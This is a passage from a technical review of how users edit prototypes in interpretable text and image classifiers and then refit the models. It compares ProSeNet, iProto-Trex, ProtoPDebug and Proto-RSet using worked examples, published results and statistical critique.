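All these effects depend on distances or angles that the user cannot see and can only estimate by reading. One of ProSeNet's Yelp prototypes shows how far off the estimate can be. It describes good pizza but extremely slow delivery, and it counts towards "negative" with a weight of 2.09. The three neighbours that Ming and colleagues list are complaints about bland food, a rule against mixing items, and high prices. Their similarity scores are 0.76, 0.76 and 0.71, so deleting the prototype would lower each one's negative total by about 1.5, though a user might expect the deletion to affect reviews about delivery. The neighbours share the prototype's form, in which praise comes first and "but" follows.

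Opening words also seem to matter. Another prototype begins "really really good", and all four of its listed neighbours begin "really good", although their subjects differ.

Ming and colleagues tested the match with human judgement more systematically. They showed crowd workers a review and three prototypes: the model's closest match and two picked at random from the rest. The workers chose the prototype with the most similar sentiment or answered "none of the above". When questions where "none" won are excluded, the most popular answer was the model's closest match only 61.8% of the time and a random prototype the rest of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects the difficulty of the task, because individual workers agreed with the most popular answer only 66.7% of the time.

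Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that specially crafted noise could mislead ProtoPNet's comparisons between images and prototypes. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based image models, suggests changing one feature of the input at a time, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches, to find out which feature produced the similarity score.

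The same check works for text and needs no retraining. For the pizza prototype, a user could take a neighbouring review, remove the "but" while keeping the complaint, and compare the review's similarity to the prototype before and after the change. A large drop would suggest that deleting the prototype will mostly affect reviews that mix praise with complaint, whatever they complain about.

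## Refitting the model around the user's prototypes

After a user edits the prototypes, the classifier's class weights still suit the old set, so a refit adjusts them to the new one. The published methods for text differ in how much else they change. ProSeNet also retrains its encoder, which can move every input and every prototype in latent space. iProto-Trex, the interactive version of Proto-Trex, keeps the encoder fixed and retrains the class weights and any prototypes the user has marked for improvement.

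### Training the encoder as well

When a ProSeNet user commits their changes, every prototype has a readable sequence, seq_i. The user typed or chose some of these sequences, and the rest come from the original training. Ming and Qu then fine-tune the model on the training data. Each training step has three parts:

1. The encoder, r, turns a batch of training sequences into vectors, and the model computes similarity scores, class totals and the loss as usual.
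2. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the class weights to lower the loss, but does not adjust the prototype vectors directly.
3. The updated encoder encodes each prototype's sequence again, and the result becomes that prototype's vector: p_i = r(seq_i).

Ming and Qu skip projection during the refit, because it could replace the user's sequence with a different one from the training data.

Without the third part, the screen would still show a prototype's text, such as a complaint about cold food, but the model would compare inputs with a vector that no longer matched that text. Re-encoding after every step prevents this. Ordinary ProSeNet training projects only once every four epochs (passes through the training data) and lets the vectors move away from their texts in between.

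The refit keeps the text of every prototype unchanged, including those the user never edited, but training still sets their class weights. Ming and Qu describe a user's knowledge as a pattern with an input and an output, such as the phrase "food is good" and the positive class it typically indicates. The refit is guaranteed to preserve only the input. If most reviews near "food is good" in latent space end in complaints, the prototype can count towards "negative", much like the fried chicken review in Hong and colleagues' survey. The user should check the class weights again after the refit.

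The prototype vectors now depend on the encoder, but Ming and Qu do not specify whether they backpropagate through this dependence. This matters for the diversity penalty, which depends only on the distances between prototypes. If they do not, the penalty has no effect on the encoder, and a prototype that the user adds right next to an existing one may well stay there. If they do, the penalty trains the encoder to map the two texts further apart, even if they mean the same thing.

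The evidence penalty can also draw inputs towards a new prototype that they resemble only loosely. If a prototype is a complete training sequence, its distance to the nearest training input is zero, and so is its penalty. However, *System and Method for Interpretable Sequence and Time-Series Data Modeling* (Xu, Ren and Ming, 2020), a Bosch patent application for the same method, allows the search for the nearest input to be limited to the current batch, as Li and colleagues did. ProSeNet's vehicle fault model trains on 7,200 sequences in batches of 64, so fewer than one batch in a hundred contains a given prototype's own sequence. In the other batches, the penalty pulls whichever sequence is nearest towards the prototype.

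Re-encoding the prototypes at every step adds computation to training. The vehicle model has 100 prototypes and takes about 113 steps per epoch, so it would encode about 11,300 prototype sequences for every 7,200 training sequences. Skipping projection saves some computation, especially when ProSeNet also shortens its prototypes, because the computation needed to search for a shorter version grows with the square of the sequence length. The vehicle model's encoder is a small recurrent network with 50 hidden units, and training a large transformer this way would take far more computation.

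Training the encoder as well can be worthwhile if the encoder itself is at fault. If it places praise for prices and complaints about them only 0.1 apart, for example, a prototype with a class weight of 2.0 can barely separate them, wherever the user puts it. Training can move the two kinds of review further apart, but it may not, because the refit uses the same reviews and labels that produced the fault and adds only the user's changes to the prototypes.

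### Prototype drift

All inputs pass through the same encoder, so a training step that changes one review's vector usually changes many others. An untouched prototype keeps its text during ProSeNet's refit, but its vector and neighbourhood can both change (prototype drift).

A hypothetical model has two negative prototypes, one about cold food (class weight 2.0) and one about waiting (1.0). A user adds a prototype about parking and refits the model. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all the vectors lie on a line and that the two existing class weights stay the same. The table covers two reviews, one about cold soup and one about a slow kitchen that sent out lukewarm food.

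| | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the cold-food prototype | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Position of the waiting prototype | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Position of the cold-soup review | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Position of the slow-kitchen review | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Similarity of the cold-soup review to the cold-food prototype | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| Similarity of the slow-kitchen review to the cold-food prototype | 0.445 | 0.105 |
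| Similarity of the slow-kitchen review to the waiting prototype | 0.298 | 0.698 |
| Negative total for the slow-kitchen review | 1.19 | 0.91 |

The cold-soup review and the cold-food prototype both move by 0.2 in the same direction, so their similarity does not change. The slow-kitchen review moves close to the waiting prototype, which has a smaller class weight, so the review's negative total falls. If the positive prototypes contribute 1.0 both before and after the move, the review's label changes from negative to positive. The slow-kitchen review has nothing to do with parking, and a user looking at the two old prototypes would see the same texts and class weights as before.

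In practice, the class weights would change too. If the slow-kitchen review were in the training data, misclassifying it would raise the loss, so training would tend to correct the error. A new review would not benefit from this correction unless it resembled something in the training data.

Drift removes the distance limit that applied before retraining. Once the encoder changes, an edit can affect inputs at any distance.

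Ming and Qu tried the method on a Yelp model with 80 prototypes, replacing 13 and deleting 5. The other 62 kept their texts, but the refit recomputed all their vectors. Ming and Qu did not report how far these vectors moved or how many reviews changed neighbourhood.

The amount of drift also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Ming and Qu do not give the rate they used for the refit. In the original training, it was 1.0 for ten epochs and then fell by 15% per epoch, reaching about 0.10 in the vehicle model's 24th and last epoch. If a refit started again at 1.0, its first steps would be about ten times as large as the last steps of the original training, for the same gradient. A lower rate would probably cause less drift, but it would also make it harder for the encoder to correct a fault.

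Whatever the rate, refitting may change a prototype's neighbours, so the user needs to read a fresh sample of them afterwards, even for prototypes they didn't edit.

### Retraining only the class weights

iProto-Trex avoids drift by never training the encoder. After a user removes, adds or replaces a prototype, Schramowski, Friedrich and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer-based Language Models*, the first version of the Proto-Trex paper, retrain only the layer that holds the class weights.

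When the user adds a prototype, the encoder turns their sentence into a vector, and the model computes its similarity to every training review. The scores for the other prototypes don't change. Training then adjusts the class weights to fit the new set of scores. With ten prototypes and two classes, there are only 20 such weights. Ordinary Proto-Trex training ends with the same step, because projection moves the prototypes and the class weights have to adapt.

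This is also an easier mathematical problem. The inputs and prototypes cannot move, so the penalties that normally position them are constants. Training only adjusts the class weights, which cannot go below zero, to balance the penalty for wrong labels against the sparsity penalty. This problem is convex, so a long enough run with a suitable learning rate approaches the lowest loss from any starting point, although several sets of class weights may achieve it.

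Saving results from the original training can make this refit very fast. *ProtoExplorer* (de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues, 2023) does this for a deepfake detector with 40 prototypes. After a deletion, the system reuses the saved similarity scores. After a replacement, it computes scores for the new prototype from the saved encoder outputs, which take up much more space (65,536 numbers per video fragment). Retraining and testing then run in real time. The same method would suit a text model such as SBERT, because it produces only one vector per review.

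If only the class weights are refit after an edit, most reviews keep the same nearest prototype. A review's nearest prototype can change only if the edited prototype was the nearest before the edit or is the nearest after it. But every class weight can change, so the edit can still affect predictions for reviews very unlike the edited prototype.

Schramowski and colleagues show how large these changes can be by listing the three largest contributions to a prediction before and after an edit. The input is the earlier complaint about staff who are available but know too little. The user evidently replaced the most influential prototype, about staff who treat customers as a bother, with "They offer a bad service."

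| Prototype | Similarity to the input | Class weight before | Class weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff treat customers as a bother | 0.58 | 6.95 | Replaced |
| "They offer a bad service." | 0.50 | Not in the model | 3.25 |
| Late seating and a long wait for the entrée | 0.38 | 2.61 | 4.17 |
| Rude and incompetent staff | 0.36 | 2.02 | 3.01 |

The similarity scores of the last two prototypes did not change, as expected with a fixed encoder. Their class weights rose by 60% and 49%, apparently because the new prototype took over only part of the old one's role. Any review that resembles the late-entrée prototype now gets 60% more negative evidence from it, even if the review doesn't mention the staff's attitude. At a similarity of 0.5, for example, the contribution rises from 1.31 to 2.09.

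Retraining only the class weights is a good choice when the user is confident in the edit and the encoder already separates the reviews that matter. Retraining them cannot separate two reviews with the same vector, because they have the same similarity to every prototype and so the same class totals.

*ProtoTS* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) allows an even more contained edit in a model that forecasts quantities such as electricity demand. Each prototype has a vector for measuring similarity and a separate curve that contributes to the forecast. If an expert redraws the curve and nothing else changes, each forecast changes in proportion to the prototype's share in it. The expert can also have one prototype split into several finer ones. In a text classifier, the closest equivalent to redrawing a curve would be setting a class weight by hand. This would directly correct a favourable review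 that counts towards "negative", provided the next refit kept the weight fixed.

### When the user has no replacement in mind

iProto-Trex has two ways to retrain a disliked prototype while the approved ones stay frozen. Fine-tuning starts from the disliked prototype's current vector and aims for a slight change. Re-initialisation discards the vector and trains a new one from scratch. The encoder stays fixed in both cases, so a frozen prototype keeps its vector and its similarity to every input. In ProSeNet's refit, by contrast, only the text is sure to stay the same.

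Schramowski and colleagues tried both fine-tuning and re-initialisation on a 25-word prototype that complained about poor customer service and a disregard for safety features. Both methods produced the same new prototype, a 33-word review that complains about delivery, mean staff, and small and expensive portions. Test accuracy hardly changed. They judged the new text still too hard to interpret and then suggested a sentence of their own.

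This outcome is not very surprising, because the loss does not account for what the user disliked. It rewards a vector that is close to negative reviews, far from positive ones and not too close to the other prototypes. The real review nearest to such a vector may be long or rambling. Re-initialising from a different random starting point might produce a better text, but the user cannot steer the result.

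Users who accept a prototype's meaning but find its text too long can shorten it by pruning. They can raise or lower the similarity threshold of 0.8, which is fairly loose. In the Yelp model, two of the ten prototypes kept their full text because shortening them would have changed their sentiment too much.

The class weights changed considerably after pruning. For the review praising "good food and kind service", the class weight of the "Incredibly delicious!!!" prototype rose from 3.04 to 5.02. Pruning did not shorten this prototype, one of two left unchanged, and its similarity stayed at 0.84, so the increase must come from the refit. The "Oliver Rocks!" prototype had been the largest contributor at 4.20, but after pruning it was no longer among the top four and so contributed at most 0.52. Some of that drop may come from losing its last words, "Great friends great times".

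Test accuracy was the same before and after pruning. Prototypes of the same class tend to resemble one another, so quite different sets of class weights can produce similar totals. A refit can therefore change which prototypes contribute most to a prediction without affecting accuracy. In this case, a user who only wanted shorter texts would also have received a substantially different explanation.

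### Soft replacement

Soft replacement is for users who can suggest a better text but are not sure of it. The user supplies a sentence and a certainty value, c, between 0 and 1. An extra term in the loss then pulls the disliked prototype towards the user's sentence while the rest of the loss continues to act on it. For the complaint about customer service and safety features, Schramowski and colleagues suggested "They offer a bad service." and tried three values of c:

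| Certainty | Resulting prototype |
|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | The same 33-word review as with plain re-initialisation |
| c = 0.9 | A review that advises against the place and criticises its food, service and entertainment |
| c = 1.0 | "They offer a bad service." |

These results make sense if c is the similarity that the prototype has to reach. Clearly negative prototypes in this model all have similarities above 0.5 to one another, so at c = 0.5 the re-initialised prototype was already close enough to the suggestion. The extra term had no effect, and training gave the same result as plain re-initialisation. At c = 0.9, the term moved the prototype much closer to the user's sentence, but the prototype could still end up as a different review. At c = 1, the prototype's vector has to point in exactly the same direction as the user's, so the edit amounts to an ordinary replacement.

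The printed formula does not produce this behaviour. For a single disliked prototype, the extra term in the loss is:

½ · λ · max(sim(p_old, p_new), c)

Here p_old is the disliked prototype, p_new is the vector of the user's sentence, and λ sets the strength of the term. Suppose the similarity between p_old and p_new is 0.6. At c = 0.5, the maximum is 0.6, and training could lower the loss by reducing the similarity to 0.5, which would push the prototype away from the user's suggestion. At c = 1, the maximum is always 1, so the term would have no effect. Maximising the term instead does not help, because it would still be constant at c = 1.

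Schramowski and colleagues write that the loss "pushes the prototypes to be similar to the new prototype". A penalty that fits both this description and their results is:

½ · λ · max(0, c − sim(p_old, p_new))

With a similarity of 0.6, the maximum is 0 at c = 0.5, 0.3 at c = 0.9 and 0.4 at c = 1. The penalty pulls the prototype towards the suggestion only while their similarity is below c. This was probably the intended loss, and the printed version was probably a slip in notation. The same paper makes a similar slip in its rule for keeping class weights from going negative, which it gives as min(w, 0). That rule would set every positive weight to zero, yet the weights in the paper's examples are all positive.

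In this Yelp model, a user who is "50% certain" and enters 0.5 therefore gets the same result as one who made no suggestion, so c can't be read as a percentage of certainty. It is useful only above the usual similarity between prototypes of the same class, which will differ between encoders and datasets. Even when c is 0.9, an input's similarity to the prototype can differ from its similarity to the suggestion by up to 0.45.

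If the pull toward c is weak, the other terms in the loss could keep the prototype from reaching it. Schramowski and colleagues tried strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for the extra term and found that 0.5 worked best.

### Choosing a refit

The choice depends on what the user is sure of and how much change they can accept elsewhere in the model. The table leaves out methods that enforce an edit with added penalties and methods that avoid retraining a neural network, such as the one Donnelly and colleagues propose.

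| What the user is sure of | Acceptable change | Suitable refit | What can change besides the edited prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prototype should go, or a specific text should be added or substituted | Small | Make the edit and retrain the class weights | All class weights, and neighbourhoods next to the edit |
| The prototype is right but its text is too long | Small | Prune at a similarity threshold of 0.8 or higher, then retrain the class weights | All class weights, and neighbourhoods next to the shortened prototype |
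| The prototype is roughly right | Small to moderate | Fine-tune it and freeze the others | All class weights, and neighbourhoods next to the prototype |
| A suggested text is roughly right | Moderate | Use soft replacement, with c above the usual similarity between prototypes of that class | All class weights, and neighbourhoods around the old and new positions |
| The prototype is wrong, but the user has no alternative | Moderate | Re-initialise it and freeze the others | All class weights, and neighbourhoods around the old and new positions |
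| The prototype texts are right, but the encoder places opposite kinds of review together | Large | Use ProSeNet's refit with a low learning rate, then read new samples of neighbours | The encoder, all class weights, and every prototype's vector and neighbourhood |

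## Enforcing an edit with penalties or a precomputed set of models

Neither ProSeNet's refit nor iProto-Trex's retraining of the class weights keeps a record of what the user rejected. If the training data contain a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label without being a valid reason for it), a refit can learn it again after the user deletes the prototype that revealed it. ProtoPDebug adds penalties to the loss to counter this. Proto-RSet computes in advance which class weights fit the training data about equally well, then picks weights that satisfy the user's edits. Both methods were designed for ProtoPNet-style image classifiers, and there appear to be no published tests of either on text.

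### Forbidden and valid concepts

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, which is designed for image prototypes that show something irrelevant, such as the branch a bird is sitting on. Deleting these prototypes is not always enough. In one test, every training photograph of a species carried a coloured square, and both of the species' prototypes learned the square. When a diversity penalty kept the two apart, one still learned the square and the other matched nothing useful, so deleting the first would have left the model with no good way to recognise the species.

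ProtoPDebug works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the program shows the user the training images that match it best (5 or 10 in the experiments), with the matching area highlighted.
2. If the area shows a shortcut, the program cuts it out, encodes it and adds the vector to a set of forbidden concepts, either for one class or for all.
3. If the area shows a particularly good reason for the label, its vector goes into a set of valid concepts.
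4. The program fine-tunes the network with a penalty for each set, and a new round begins. The process ends when the user finds no more shortcuts.

Let P_k be the prototypes of class k, F_k its forbidden concepts and V_k its valid ones. K is the number of classes, and s is the similarity score. The penalties are:

forgetting = (1/K) · Σ_k max s(p, f), over all p in P_k and f in F_k

remembering = −(1/K) · Σ_k min s(p, v), over all p in P_k and v in V_k

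The forgetting penalty is the highest similarity between any prototype and any forbidden concept in each class, averaged over the classes. The remembering penalty is the lowest similarity between any prototype and any valid concept in each class, averaged in the same way and negated, so that raising this similarity lowers the loss. The refit minimises the ordinary loss plus λ_f times the forgetting penalty and λ_r times the remembering penalty. A forbidden concept stays in its set in later rounds, so the penalty still applies after the prototype that revealed the shortcut has gone.

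Bontempelli and colleagues start from the stricter goal of finding, among the parameters that avoid the forbidden concepts, those closest to the old ones. But the loss they minimise has no term for closeness, so it does not directly limit how far an edit's effects spread. However, they froze the pretrained part of the encoder in their experiments, which limits prototype drift.

When a class has several valid concepts, the remembering penalty can also favour merging two good prototypes into one vague one. Suppose one negative prototype sits on the valid concept "cold food" and another on "rude waiter", at a distance of 1.5. With ProSeNet's similarity score, the least similar pair of prototype and concept scores 0.11. If both prototypes moved to the midpoint, every pair would score 0.57, which would lower the penalty. A safer version for text would use each valid concept's similarity to its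 nearest prototype, so that one good match per concept would be enough.

### Experiments on birds and chest X-rays

In the first experiment, on five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues added a coloured square to the training photographs of three species, using a different colour for each, and left the test photographs clean. Given one example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on clean photographs, although it occasionally learned to rely on water, which was not among the examples it was given. They compared it with IAIA-BL, an earlier method in which people mark the irrelevant pixels of individual images. With three marked images, IAIA-BL did no better than an uncorrected network, and even with every training image marked it fell short of the network trained on clean photographs.

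They then tested natural backgrounds, choosing 20 species whose backgrounds were especially misleading and correcting the worst five. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. In a later version of the experiment, groups of ten crowd workers judged the prototypes and the average reached 0.69, with two species accounting for about four fifths of the gain. The workers judged 19 of 97 highlighted areas to be background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. Some of the background areas found in later rounds were new shortcuts, such as the sea. The published scores cover only the five corrected species, so the effect on the other 15 is unknown.

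The third experiment tested COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays, using test images from different collections than the training images. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over the rounds of correction. Without the remembering penalty, the final F1 was 0.40.

Enouen and Galhotra later got much weaker results from ProtoPDebug. They applied it to PIP-Net using the removals chosen by their six users, and measured accuracy on the group of images that each model handled worst:

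| Method | Bird photographs (%) | MetaShift, a second image dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Ordinary retraining lost part of the small gain from removal, and ProtoPDebug lost all of it. This is probably because backgrounds still help predict the training labels, and a penalty on particular image patches leaves the model other ways to detect them. In Enouen and Galhotra's smaller model, whose concepts have names, ordinary retraining replaced deleted background concepts with new ones such as "water" and "bamboo".

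Their own method, CBDebug, changes the training data instead. It scores every training image against the removed prototypes. A small classifier then learns to distinguish real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If it gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the image gets a training weight of η/(1 − η). This lowers the weight of a waterbird photographed on water and raises the weight of one photographed on land. Finally, CBDebug pastes patches showing the removed concepts into some of the low-weight images and keeps their labels, much as CAIPI swaps irrelevant words in a document.

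The weighting step would work unchanged on text because it needs only similarity scores and labels. If negative reviews often name a waiter, for example, negative reviews that name nobody would gain weight. But CBDebug's results varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points on the bird photographs.

### Using the penalties on text

Bontempelli and colleagues point out that iProto-Trex has no forgetting penalty, so it is prone to relearning shortcuts. They call adding one "straightforward". The penalty's formulas can be reused because they require only vectors and similarity scores, but several other parts of the method need changes.

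The cut-out is the hardest part to replace. An image encoder of this type produces a vector for each region, so the program can find the region that matched. SBERT produces one vector for a whole review, so the user would have to select a phrase, such as a waiter's name. The encoder might place that phrase far from the reviews that contain it, and the penalty would then keep prototypes away from the wrong part of the vector space. ProtoryNet avoids much of this problem because it encodes each sentence separately, so a user could forbid a sentence.

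The penalty has no effect if the refit trains only the class weights, because every prototype's similarity to every forbidden concept is then constant. It would be more useful when iProto-Trex re-initialises a disliked prototype, because the loss would then include what the user disliked. Even then, the new prototype must start away from the forbidden text, because the slope of exp(−d²) is zero at a distance of zero and the penalty would not move it.

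A penalty on cosine similarity can be too strong, because prototypes of the same class tend to be similar. If a user forbids one negative review, the penalty keeps pushing the nearest remaining negative prototype away from that review, even if the prototype is sound. Penalising only similarity above a threshold such as 0.8 would prevent most of this.

Bontempelli and colleagues turned projection off because it tended to move prototypes closer to the shortcuts, but a text classifier needs projection to keep its prototypes readable. One solution would be to exclude training texts too similar to a forbidden concept, then project each prototype onto the nearest remaining text.

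### Finding all the class weights that fit

Many models can fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call this collection a Rashomon set. Donnelly and colleagues compute part of this set for a ProtoPNet. They freeze the encoder and the prototypes so that only the class weights can vary, then look for all class weights that keep the training loss under a limit. In most of their experiments, the limit is 10% above the lowest loss they can reach.

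Let w* be the class weights with the lowest loss, L*, and let θ be the limit. Near w*, the loss for other class weights w is approximately:

L(w) ≈ L* + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at the lowest point. The class weights with an approximate loss of at most θ form an ellipsoid centred on w*. It is long in directions where changing the weights has little effect on the loss and short in the others.

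Deleting prototype j means setting its weight to zero, and all the weight vectors with w_j = 0 lie on a plane. The program finds where this plane cuts the ellipsoid. The intersection is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can delete another prototype in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every acceptable model uses that prototype, and the program reports that it cannot be deleted.

A user can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight. The resulting set is no longer an ellipsoid, so Proto-RSet applies these requirements after all the deletions and solves a separate optimisation problem to find suitable weights.

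For 200 classes with 10 prototypes each, the full Hessian has 160 billion entries, or 640 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Donnelly and colleagues give 5.12 terabytes, apparently counting bits as bytes. To reduce its size, they let each prototype count only towards its own class, which cuts the matrix to 4 million entries. With the same restriction, a text model with 10 prototypes would need 100 entries.

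### What a deletion costs

A hypothetical model has two prototypes of the same class, whose best weights are 2 and 1. The diagonal entries of H are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are ρ. When ρ is close to 1, the two prototypes' scores rise and fall together on the training data.

Deleting the first prototype changes its weight by −2. If the second weight changes by δ, the loss increases by:

½ (4 − 4ρδ + δ²)

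This is smallest when δ = 2ρ, so the second weight becomes 1 + 2ρ and the loss increases by 2(1 − ρ²). Without any adjustment to the second weight, the increase would be 2 for any ρ. Suppose the limit allows an increase of 0.1:

| ρ | Increase in loss | New second weight | Can the first prototype go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.80 | No |
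| 0.99 | 0.04 | 2.98 | Yes |

Deleting a prototype barely affects the fit to the training data when another prototype can replace it. At ρ = 0.99, the second prototype takes on nearly all of the deleted weight, so the training reviews get almost the same totals as before. If the user deleted the first prototype because it relied on a shortcut, the second may well rely on the same shortcut, and its weight has almost tripled.

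The same shift occurs in real models. When Donnelly and colleagues deleted prototype 414 from one of their models, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled, although the two looked fairly different. In a bird model, deleting one prototype of the least auklet raised the weight of another from 5.01 to 9.03.

### Tests of Proto-RSet

Donnelly and colleagues tested all 18 pairings of three image datasets (birds, cars and dogs) with six encoders. Once a ProtoPNet had been trained, computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes for every pair. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each model. Proto-RSet took at most a few seconds per removal, and test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

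They compared it with four alternatives:

- setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero
- doing so and then retraining the class weights with a penalty on the removed ones
- fixing the removed weights at zero and optimising the rest, which they call hard removal
- ProtoPDebug

The paper is inconsistent about which of these also kept their accuracy: it is hard removal in the main text but retraining with a penalty in a figure caption. Hard removal would be less surprising, because it directly solves the problem that Proto-RSet approximates. Retraining with a penalty did not reliably keep the removed weights at zero, and their combined size grew with the number of removals.

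In the user study with coloured squares, the model had 1,509 prototypes, of which the researchers judged 27 to be clearly based on the squares. Of the 51 people who completed the task, they rejected 20 for finding too few of these prototypes or for removing more than two prototypes from images without a square. For the other 31, they applied each person's removals with several methods:

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points, ± standard deviation) |
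|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Class weights retrained with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average accuracy, but its results were erratic, and some models lost much of their accuracy. Proto-RSet was reliable and about 45 times faster, but on average it did not improve accuracy on clean images, even though users had removed the prototypes that relied on the squares.

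Donnelly and colleagues also corrected models using the feedback of one user who had found all 27 prototypes, then counted the prototypes that still focused on squares. ProtoPDebug's model had 21 (6.3% of its prototypes) and Proto-RSet's had 7 (0.5%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProtoPDebug because it received all the feedback in a single round, whereas it relies on the user to catch new shortcuts in the next round.

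The last test used a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to remove 10 of its 21 prototypes because they duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. Proto-RSet removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It reported that it could not remove the tenth. When the researchers removed it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

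They later got around this by adding 25 new prototypes, taken from random parts of the training images. Nine of these focused on the background, so they removed them along with the original ten. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original. The warning therefore applied only to the prototypes available at the time. For a text model, the equivalent would be to encode random training reviews, and each new prototype would come with readable text.

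### Limits of the guarantee

Proto-RSet guarantees that the deleted prototypes have zero weight and that the approximate training loss stays under the limit. The approximation is good near the best weights, but deleting a prototype with a large weight can move the model far from them. For example, if a model has a single negative prototype that every review matches with a score of 1, and 90% of the reviews are negative, the best class weight is about 2.20. The approximation predicts that deleting the prototype would raise the loss by 0.22, but the true increase is 0.37. If 99% of the reviews were negative, the predicted increase would be 0.10 and the true increase 0.64. A program can catch such errors by calculating the actual training loss after each deletion.

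Even an exact limit on training loss would not limit changes on new inputs. In the example with ρ = 0.99, the two prototypes have nearly equal scores on the training reviews that determine H. Suppose a new review scores only 0.1 on the first prototype but 0.9 on the second. The deletion raises its class total from 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.10 to 2.98 × 0.9 = 2.68. This makes the odds of that class almost five times as high, a change that would not show up in the training loss.

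In general, models that fit equally well can disagree about individual cases, which matters most when each case is a person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines this problem in medical imaging. For each combination of dataset and architecture, it compares 50 networks that differ only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if K of n training examples change, every model in the old set is also in the new one once the loss limit is raised by an amount proportional to K/n. This is reassuring if a user corrects a few labels. It helps much less if a shortcut disappears altogether, as in the user study, where half of the classes had coloured squares in training and none did in validation. K/n is then so large that the higher limit would admit many poor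 models.

A shortcut also makes the loss limit less meaningful. If waiters' names predict complaints in the training data, a model that ignores the names should have a higher training loss. Proto-RSet may therefore block the deletion the user most needs. Donnelly and colleagues allowed for this in the user study by setting the limit 20% above the lowest loss instead of 10%, but there is no general rule for how far to raise it.

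### Using Proto-RSet on text

Proto-RSet works with any model that applies a softmax to weighted sums of fixed similarity scores. Proto-Trex qualifies, and so does ProSeNet if its encoder is frozen. ProtoryNet does not, because a recurrent network processes its matches. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the method would also suit medical signals such as heart and brain recordings, but they did not test it on any.

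ProSeNet and Proto-Trex do not allow negative class weights, but the ellipsoid can include them. The Hessian entry for two prototypes of opposite classes is negative, so deleting one tends to lower the weight of the other. With ρ = −0.6 in the example above, the second weight would fall from 1 to −0.2. The program would therefore have to constrain every weight to be at least zero, which it can do with the same optimisation that handles minimum weights.

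Speed is a much smaller advantage for text. With 10 prototypes and two classes, a program can fix the deleted weights at zero, optimise the rest and compare the true training loss with the limit, which gives the same kind of warning without an approximation. The set of models is still useful for choosing among acceptable edits. A program could search it for the model whose predictions on a large collection of unlabelled reviews differ least from the original's, which would directly limit the edit's reach on reviews of that kind.

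Later work has begun to vary more than the class weights. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds sets of equally good models that predict named concepts before labels. Its framework resembles an ensemble whose models share a frozen encoder but have separate small LoRA updates. A similar set for text could include models that place praise and complaints about price further apart, which no choice of class weights can do.

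## What experiments with edited sequence prototypes found

In the published experiments on text, editing prototypes barely changed a model's accuracy, even when people edited nearly a quarter of them. This matters to users who only want more readable prototypes. There is much less evidence that edits improve a model's predictions or bring its reasons closer to a person's. The experiments were small, and the one with the most edits reported no control retrain (the same extra training without the edits), so it is unclear how much of any change came from training longer.

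### Crowd workers edit ProSeNet

Ming and Qu tested editing on ProSeNet's Yelp model with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. ProSeNet can also classify heart recordings and protein sequences, but restaurant reviews suit this study because almost anyone can judge their sentiment.

In the first round, crowd workers answered 70 of the similarity questions described earlier, which offered the model's closest prototype and two random ones. Each question received about 12 valid answers. Crowd workers then applied the delete-or-replace rule to the model's 80 prototypes, revising 13 and removing 5. After the refit, Ming and Qu ran a second round of questions. The most popular choice was the model's closest prototype in 61.8% of the scored questions before the edits and 68.2% after. Test accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points.

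Ming and Qu describe the rise in agreement as significant, but the numbers don't support this. About 61 questions per round remained after excluding those where "none of the above" won, so the rise of 6.4 points amounts to about four questions. The standard error of the difference is about 8.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 23.

Comparing the same reviews in both rounds could be more precise, but not enough to make the result statistically significant. In the most favourable case, only four questions would have changed, all in the model's favour. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight (12.5%), which misses the usual 5% threshold.

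Each round collected about 840 answers, but the effective sample is smaller because each question gives only one hit or miss for the model. Extra answers to a question make the most popular choice more reliable, but they don't add scored questions. A study would need about 870 scored questions in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 61.8% to 68.2%.

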